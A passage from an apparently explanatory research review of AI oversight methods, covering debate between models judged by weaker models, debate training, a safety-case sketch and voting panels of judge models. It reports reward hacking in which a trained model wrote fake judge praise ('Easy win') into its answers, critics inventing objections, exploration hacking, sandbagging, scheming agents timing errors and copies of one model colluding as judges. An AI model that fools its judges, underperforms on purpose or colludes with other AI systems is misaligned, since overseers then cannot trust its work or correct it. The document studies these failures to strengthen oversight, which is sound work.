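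Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. On the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell from about 49% to 22% for the Gemini pair, 70% to 47% for Opus and 61% to 33% for Qwen. As a share of all verdicts, accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judges were hardly more likely to reject correct solutions.

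The comparison looks different for Opus 4.5 if the baseline is a judge that sees only the solution, with no speeches. In that setting, 21% of its verdicts were rejections of correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening speech almost eliminated these errors, but made the judge slightly more likely to accept wrong solutions.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening, its verdicts matched those from the full debate 94–99% of the time on the three successful pairs. For Opus, this shorter version cost about $0.76 per puzzle instead of $1.55. This is surprising because debate's theoretical power comes from having many rounds. But these tasks had a single answer that the judge could read in full, and nobody had trained the debaters to use later rounds well. In a dispute about 180 facts behind a study, one opening statement may not lead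 the judge to a fact it can check.

### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, with success rates of 76–91% as checkers and 60–74% as solvers. This wasn't enough to meet the first condition on the two pairs where debate failed, because the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic could.

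*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where both conditions held. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. The proposer's code treated the request as impossible only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples in the problem, found no error and accepted the code. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, tried three nodes with a sum of three, found that the minimum was five, and rejected the code.

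In a case from the gpt-oss pair, the critic found that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, but the code had no such rule. The judge then dismissed the objection with 99% confidence without ever looking at the relevant line.

To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and record whether each correct verdict included the judge's own check. In the three successful pairs, between 88% and 100% of correct verdicts included one in both full consultancy and full debate. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. In debate, these two judges apparently tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking for themselves. Nobody compared Claude's ratings with a human reader's,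 but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small rating errors to explain.

The successful judges' macro-F1 scores were also within three points of their critics' scores. A judge can confirm an objection by checking it, but still seems to miss most of the errors the critic misses. In the Gemini debates, the critic wrongly endorsed 8.3% of all solutions, and the judge wrongly accepted the same percentage. The critics had little reason to lie, because the format allowed both sides to win and nobody had trained them to lie. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of a capable second opinion than about whether a weak judge can catch a dishonest expert.

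### How much five pairs can show

Of the five pairs, the three successes are those where the critic's advantage over the judge was largest. A ranking unrelated to success would put these three first one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose three pairs out of five. The researchers also considered other explanations, including the judge's raw ability and the gap between checking and solving, so it is less surprising that one explanation fits well.

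These data can't separate the two conditions, because both failed on the same two pairs. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, and they included both logic pairs. Perhaps debate works better with stronger models or on harder puzzles. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

A further experiment supports the first condition more directly. They kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates and changed only the judge or its prompt.

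| Judge and prompt | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2 |

Debate scored nearly the same every time. Its advantage shrank because the judge needed less help, and was no longer statistically significant in the last row. The original prompt's instructions to distrust the proposer and look for counterexamples had made the smaller Qwen judge worse in consultancy. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, so it wasn't better in general.

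Debate may not keep helping more as the judge falls further behind the debaters, because the judge still has to be able to check a debater's objection. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which every oversight protocol tested became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, on a different set of programming problems, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90% after debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. They traced this to faulty problem descriptions and tests, and a later review found defects in 57% of the 1,140 problems. If the tests don't match the description, a debater can defend code truthfully and still mislead the judge about whether the code will pass. Elasky and colleagues left out mathematics for a similar reason, because models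 often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense.

This leaves open how well debate would work for the department, since no hidden test can show whether a data choice is defensible. The researchers recommend first trying the critic and judge on a small set of cases with known answers. The department could use old studies whose errors are now known, and measure whether the critic finds those errors more reliably than the official does and whether the official opens the files before agreeing.

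### Looking for the point of disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak judge shouldn't have to decide a contest between debaters. In their protocol, two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict and states which model has the better argument on each. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns, or until they agree, and the judge reviews their final positions.

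They tested it on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than the models they judged.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

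Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets. It also beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations when the researchers balanced the questions so that each consultant started out right about half the time, so one consultant being stronger does not fully explain the lead.

Even so, the comparison isn't a fair test of oversight. The consultants agreed on an answer to at least 96% of the questions, and in the 607 cases the researchers counted, GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer 605 times. The 62.1% therefore measures how well two models settle a question between themselves. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, they settled on the wrong answer in more than a third of cases. On average they did slightly worse than the stronger consultant had done before the discussion, although an overseer might not know which consultant that was.

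The debate judge had a harder job because it always faced two opposing arguments, and it did about as well as random guessing between the two answers. Debate thus did poorly with very weak judges, which fits the finding that a critic is of little use to a judge who can't check its claims. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers also tried GPT-4 as a judge. With the stronger judges on each question set, debate was ahead by about three points.

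Dishonesty seems likely to harm disagreement resolution, the protocol Jiang and colleagues propose, more than it harms debate. They assume that both consultants follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would harm both protocols in similar ways. But debate keeps the honest side arguing until the end, so the judge at least hears the objection. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest consultant only has to persuade the honest one to give in, and the judge then sees two models in agreement. A fairer test would assign one consultant a wrong answer to defend, but Jiang and colleagues leave experiments with assigned positions to future work.

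## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of the debaters in experiments so far were not trained to debate. Training could improve debate if critics learn to find real mistakes, or make it worse if both sides learn what fools their particular judge.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the model in training play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems.

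1. As the proposer, the model reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. As the critic, the same model gets a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The smaller judge model reads both and gives eight verdicts on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.
5. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring solutions and critiques become more likely. The judge stays frozen, meaning that it never changes.

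In self-play, a model trains by debating itself. To decide which responses to reward, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. About half of the samples train the proposer, and the rest train the critic.

The critic loses reward when the proposer tricks the judge, so it has an incentive to expose the trick. The critic also improves along with the proposer, since they are the same model.

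The experiment compared three protocols. In the answer-only protocol, the judge reads only the solution. The second protocol adds a critique, and the third also adds a rebuttal from the proposer. To get a rough ceiling on performance, the researchers also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. In the other runs, the researchers used the known answers only for measurement, since an overseer who had the true answers wouldn't need a judge.

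### What the critic changed

| Source of the reward | Runs | Judge's MCC during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the answer only | 3 | Falls steadily | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 4 | Stays stable for much longer | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | No judge | 77.3% |

In the answer-only runs, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked later but stayed close to that peak.

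The higher peak is probably the less important result. The researchers used the true answers to find each run's peak. A department that trained an agent to write sound studies couldn't do this, so it wouldn't know when the agent had stopped getting better and started getting more persuasive. It would need a method whose results stay good even if training goes on too long.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap is also rough, because the ceiling comes from a single run.

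Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training to look for the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about. Both roles improved at first and seemed to level off about 40% of the way through training, with no clear cycle. The test might have missed a slow cycle because the opponents were so close together in training.

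### How the answer-only model fooled the judge

The model trained without a critic learned to write the judge's approval into its own solutions. About 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or an opponent 30% of the way through training, and nearly all of them did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Each of letters 1 to 7 could then be either typed or still in the pile, so the model answered 2⁷ = 128.

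In fact, the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are done. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities, and summing over every choice of letters gives 704. After its wrong answer, the model wrote imagined reviews in which the opponent finds no flaws and the judge praises the logic, along with the remark "Easy win". The real judge repeated the argument, including the assumption about letter 9, and approved it.

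When there was a critic, these tricks didn't appear late in training, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the proposer minimised an expression by plugging in a value that the variables could never produce. The critic explained the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked and rejected it.

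Simpler remedies without a critic did worse than the answer-only protocol. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster reward hacking. Making the model number its steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually became more severe.

The ability to fool a judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the model trained on true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap in the answer-only model's reward was far smaller. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar on every problem, whereas the mathematics differs. If so, a model could learn a trick from a small number of problems that reward it.

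### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers repeated the experiment with the weakened judge, which had to respond briefly without reasoning first and so probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Its verdicts were still most reliable when it read a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with the answer alone. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal worked almost as well as training with the normal judge and only a critique.

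A rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from one in debates between untrained models. Extra rounds may therefore matter mainly when the judge can't do the work itself, the situation debate is meant for.

The debaters' arguments were less encouraging. When the proposer couldn't reply, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and it easily swayed the weakened judge. When the proposer could reply, it used capitals and accusations too, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. An overseer couldn't rely on the critic's objections, though this might be acceptable to one who only wanted the proposer's solutions.

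### Models told to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Early in training it tried to, sometimes clumsily. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level.

This also happened without a critic, so debate can't fully explain it. The judge could often recognise a correct solution, and solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. Debate again helped by keeping the judge reliable for longer.

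The researchers also told both sides to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer again learned to solve the problems, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing it. The critic had little incentive to stop, because when a solution is correct, it gets more reward for lying successfully than for conceding.

The researchers call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test. Training can remove a prompted habit once it lowers the model's reward. A model that had learned a harmful goal might hide it and perform well throughout training, so its reward and accuracy curves could look just as good.

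### Critics that win without being right

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess, which restored the balance. They think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

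The limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. In the department's case, 150 words would be enough to say that the survey codes missing incomes as 99, but perhaps not to show why a choice of statistical model is indefensible.

Asking the critic to be honest didn't help. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic with a more adversarial prompt. The reward overrode the critic's instructions, as it had overridden a bad instruction to the proposer.

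One alternative is to reward the critic when a verdict is correct. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of solutions whose correctness they knew. When they rewarded the critic for its own verdict on each solution, it learned to classify them reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too erratic or too rarely changed its verdict.

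The task adds to this difficulty because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A judge who has confirmed a flaw may still have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is wrong. Debate loses some of its theoretical advantage when refuting one step doesn't settle the question. The immigration study suits debate better because a single false claim is enough to make it unsound.

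### Why other experiments found less

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested self-play training on questions about long texts. Judges answered more accurately when debaters were trained to win, but training consultants to persuade didn't improve accuracy. The debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training improves a model's own answers. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the team said that debate still needed more evidence.

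Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a concurrent experiment that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it would first say the solution seemed correct, then denounce it at the end, when the proposer could no longer reply.

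The proposer improved even though its judge got worse. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so it depends on how much more reward a right solution gets than a wrong one. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If a harsh critic lowers these rates to 45% and 5%, the judge's accuracy falls from 82% to 55%, but the gap between the two rates stays at 40 percentage points.

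| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% | 0.42 |
| After | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 55% | 0.33 |

The judge is now right barely more than half the time, but a correct solution still gets 0.4 more reward on average than a wrong one, so the proposer can keep learning. It would stop learning if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution.

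Several differences in design could explain why judge hacking was worse in the concurrent experiment. Kenton and colleagues note that the model used there, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to report, so bluffing may be the only way to win more often. The critic could also write critiques of several hundred words. It spoke last, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main protocol.

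The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. Critics exploited the judge in both, though in one, word limits mostly prevented this as long as the judge was allowed to reason.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training that uses less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles, the group had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The group then favoured the responses that scored best, as training would, without retraining the debater.

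The method draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. The solution ranked j-th from the bottom is the one kept with probability

(j/N)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, this method picks the top solution 18% of the time. The researchers can select critiques the same way, favouring those that lower the judge's score the most, and so vary the selection pressure on each side separately.

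On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised its approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no further significant difference on any of the three task types. A follow-up found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critiques helped little except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

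Their transcripts suggest one reason. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. One critique tested it on a path of three points, starting from the middle. It calculated 6 steps and reported that the program's answer matched, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used the same path but calculated 4 steps, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the program failed, but its calculation was wrong too. The judge had to reply with a single word, so it had no room to check the calculations.

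These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than answer-only training. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Selection experiments might not show this need because they treat each question separately. In real training, a proposer can discover a trick that works against a frozen critic on thousands of questions, while a critic that keeps learning can respond. Choosing among ten samples also applies only mild optimization pressure, and Arcadia Alignment notes that training the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one.

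Neither result is conclusive. Arcadia Alignment's experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critics, and its debaters couldn't reason before they wrote. The frozen critics that Kenton and colleagues tried were separate models, so they may have failed for reasons other than freezing. A direct test would train two proposers against copies of the same critic, one frozen and one still learning.

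### From a good debater to a safe system

Even if debate training works on mathematics, a developer needs further arguments to conclude that the trained agent is safe to use. Buhl and Pfau sketch a safety case for an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The agent receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the data centre.

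The argument for training models by debate assumes that honesty is the winning strategy. This requires that the debate reach nearly the same verdict as an impossibly long one in which people consider every argument and counterargument, and that the longer debate lead to the truth. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first requirement. The second fails if people make systematic errors or if the truth is hard to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising from having seen many like it, but be unable to prove it.

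The training experiments provide the most direct evidence on this premise, and it is mixed. Proposers usually did best by being right, at least when there was a critic and the judge could reason, but critics did best by objecting whether or not they had found an error. None of these experiments used the recursive protocols from the proofs, so they don't show whether those protocols would make critics honest.

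Training also has to find the honest solution. It may instead settle where neither side gains from small changes to its strategy, even though a very different strategy would do better. Kenton and colleagues observed a levelling-off, which suggests that training had settled, but accuracy was still below the ceiling, and they don't know why.

The next premise is that models don't deliberately avoid exploring some behaviours during training. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a critic that never uses a certain counterargument will never earn a reward for it. A model could exploit this to keep its behaviour from changing, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models fine-tuned to underperform on purpose can resist training meant to bring out their abilities.

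Buhl and Pfau say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has explored enough. One of their suggestions is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, this is some evidence that the proposer wasn't holding back. None of the debate experiments tests the premise that the model has explored enough. The models told to mislead soon followed the reward, but this is little evidence of how a model trying to avoid being changed would behave.

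Good behaviour must then persist in deployment, where the agent meets new tasks and may realise that its training is over. The proposed solution is to keep training the agent throughout deployment, with debates assessing every action it takes and the developer regularly retraining it on the results. A separate checker model would also debate the finished paper several times, and the developer would use the paper only if it passed every time. The experiments don't test whether good behaviour persists in deployment either, since Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on new problems of the same kind as those used in training.

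Finally, the developer must be able to tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and Pfau assume that each error could be as harmful as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would still take several errors. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs five bad ones to sabotage a project. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least five bad actions is about 0.4%. If each action has a 1% chance of being bad, that rises to 97%.

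A scheming agent wouldn't make its errors independently. It could save them for one important run and keep the same average error rate. The sketch therefore requires that runs can't coordinate. The resets are meant to prevent coordination, but copies of one model might follow the same plan without communicating.

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. By that definition, the model that Kenton and colleagues trained by debate had an error rate of about 25% on new problems at its best, though it probably made many of those errors because it couldn't do the mathematics. Buhl and Pfau don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

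## Voting among models: the theorem and the measured independence of voters

A debate ends with one judge's verdict, so a mistake by that judge decides the outcome. Under a k-of-n voting rule, the decision depends on several judges. The department could give the immigration study to nine judge models and accept it if at least five approve. For the vote to catch a false claim, most of the judges have to notice it, but none has to convince the others.

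### Voting on a verdict or on an answer

Voting on a verdict differs from self-consistency, a common technique in which one model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer wins. When a question has many possible wrong answers, the mistakes may be spread across them, so a model that is right only 40% of the time can still give the right answer more often than any other. A verdict on a study is either "accept" or "reject", so all the mistaken votes go to the same answer. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority will usually be wrong.

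The department could also run its agent 20 times and keep the most common conclusion, but this wouldn't show whether any of the 20 studies was sound.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

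### Condorcet's theorem

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two verdicts, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters from n. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

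For nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes are 17.15%, 26.68%, 26.68%, 15.57% and 4.04%. These add up to a 90.1% chance that the majority is right. With 25 such voters, the chance rises to 98.3%.

Voters who are better than chance on average may still be worse than chance on flawed studies. In that case, adding independent voters makes the panel worse at catching flawed studies, which is what the department needs it to do. Suppose each judge accepts 95% of sound studies but rejects only 40% of flawed ones. If 80 studies in 100 are sound, each judge is right 84% of the time. But a majority of nine such judges, voting independently, rejects only 27% of flawed studies, and a majority of 25 rejects only 15%.

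### Voters who collude

The theorem also assumes that the voters are honest. Suppose some of the nine always vote for the wrong verdict, while the rest remain independent and right 70% of the time.

| Colluders | Right votes needed from the honest voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 80.6% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 16.8% |
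| 5 | Impossible | 0% |

With three colluders, honest voters outnumber them two to one, but the majority vote is less accurate than a coin flip. An honest majority is enough only if the honest voters are nearly always right. In a very large panel, the share of honest voters multiplied by their accuracy must exceed one half, so at 70% accuracy, more than 71% of the panel must be honest. Refereed delegation and debate, by contrast, are designed to work with only one honest participant.

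Models may be able to collude without communicating. If several judges are copies of the agent, they might each follow the same policy of recognising its work and approving it. To defend against k colluding agents, *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) proposes the design principle that at least k + 1 agents should be responsible for any harmful outcome. Nine copies of one model wouldn't provide this defence, even under different names, because all nine could collude.

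A stricter threshold makes it harder for colluders to get a flawed study accepted. With three colluders and six honest judges who each wrongly approve 30% of flawed studies, a majority rule accepts 58% of flawed studies. Requiring seven approvals out of nine cuts this to 7%. But if nobody is colluding and each judge approves 70% of sound studies, the stricter rule accepts only 46% of sound studies, compared with 90% under majority rule.

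### Voters who make the same mistakes

Honest, competent judges can still fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and φ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same one with probability

e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

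If two models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong 17% of the time.

For a panel of n judges with an average correlation of φ between pairs, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same random variation as the average of n equally correlated votes. If φ is 0.391, nine votes are equivalent to 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/φ, about 2.6.

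The effective number of votes is a useful summary, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. For example, two panels might each have three judges who are each wrong half of the time. In the first panel, either no judge is wrong or exactly two are. In the second, either exactly one judge is wrong or all three are. Each panel has four possible patterns of error, all equally likely. Every pair of judges is uncorrelated in both panels, so the formula gives both three effective votes, but the majority is right 25% of the time in the first panel and 75% in the second.

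Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all the models in a group fail together. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models tested answered incorrectly. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. No voting rule that picks one of the models' own answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of these problems.

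### The error that more voters can't remove

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate what is left when the number of voters grows without limit. In their basic model, each case has a hidden score W that affects every judge, and each judge adds a private score. All the scores follow a standard normal distribution. The latent correlation ρ is the share of the variation in judges' combined scores that comes from W.

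In an enormous panel, the private scores cancel out. The majority is wrong only when W is so unfavourable that each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, which happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Here p is one judge's accuracy, Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is Φ(−0.842/0.775), or about 13.9%. Adding judges without limit therefore reduces the error rate only from 20% to 13.9%, whereas it would fall to zero if the judges were independent.

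The latent correlation ρ differs from φ, the correlation between the errors themselves. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.37. Two studies can therefore seem to disagree more than they do if one reports ρ and the other reports φ.

### How independent the judges are

Kohli's estimate of about two effective votes comes from testing nine judges on sets of 1,000 items. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

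The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives the 2.18 effective votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items. If the judges had been independent given each item's difficulty, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number under independence was less than one. Two other sets of language questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a test in which judges chose the better of two responses gave 1.99.

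The most common human answer to an ambiguous question may be wrong, but ambiguity explains little of the correlation. The panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A bigger panel made little difference. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models the same three types of language question and measured 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Another panel of 32 was worth 1.68 effective votes at spotting toxic comments. The researchers also compared the panel's spread of votes with the spread of human opinion, a comparison that doesn't require a single correct answer. By that measure, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people on the three language tasks.

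Li and Hai's experiment is closer to oversight because its 28 models had to approve or reject finished work. There were four tasks:

- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it
- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a change that made them fail a test
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

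Each model voted four times on every item, once without randomness and three times with some, for a total of 174,384 votes. The average latent correlation between openly downloadable models from different families was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. At 80% accuracy, these figures correspond to a φ close to Kohli's 0.39, although the tasks and most of the models differed. The estimates exclude judges that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their votes vary too little to calculate a correlation.

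Going from three models to 25 reduced the combined loss from both kinds of error by 11–21% on three of the tasks. It slightly increased the loss on mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

Models' errors are also correlated outside small panels of judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on public tests and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity between models grows with capability and is associated with bias when one model judges another.

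If this trend continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. A panel may also share mistakes with the agent it is judging. If the agent and all nine judges have learned to assume that surveys leave missing incomes blank, every judge will approve the faulty script in the immigration study.

### Looking for judges that fail differently

The easiest way to form a panel is to ask one model several times. Li and Hai found that when judges answered in a single word, this produced near-copies, with a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one. When five models could reason before voting on factual claims, the correlation between repeated votes from the same model fell to 0.80, still twice the correlation between different models that reasoned. Averaging eight verdicts from one judge, as Kenton and colleagues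 did, can give a finer-grained reward, but it therefore isn't equivalent to asking eight judges.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was only 0.047 lower across families than within them. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after adjusting for ability and task.

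Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families can make their errors less correlated but has little effect on how often both accept a false claim. They tested 15 openly downloadable models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Same-family pairs both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, and different-family pairs 8.9%. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

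By their formula, if two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. Replacing an accurate judge with a less accurate one from another company could therefore easily increase the share, even if the judges' errors become less correlated.

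Probes also didn't make the models more independent. Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time in their written answers and 9.1% of the time with probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

The evidence on how reasoning affects correlation is mixed. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. In Li and Hai's experiment, reasoning lowered the correlation among openly downloadable models on factual claims and misconceptions. The data on the eight most advanced models were too sparse to show a clear change.

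Choosing judges by their measured errors seems more promising than choosing them by brand. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. They found swaps that raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel more diverse. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The top judges were redundant because they made many of the same mistakes. The gains are small, though, and finding such swaps requires cases with known answers.

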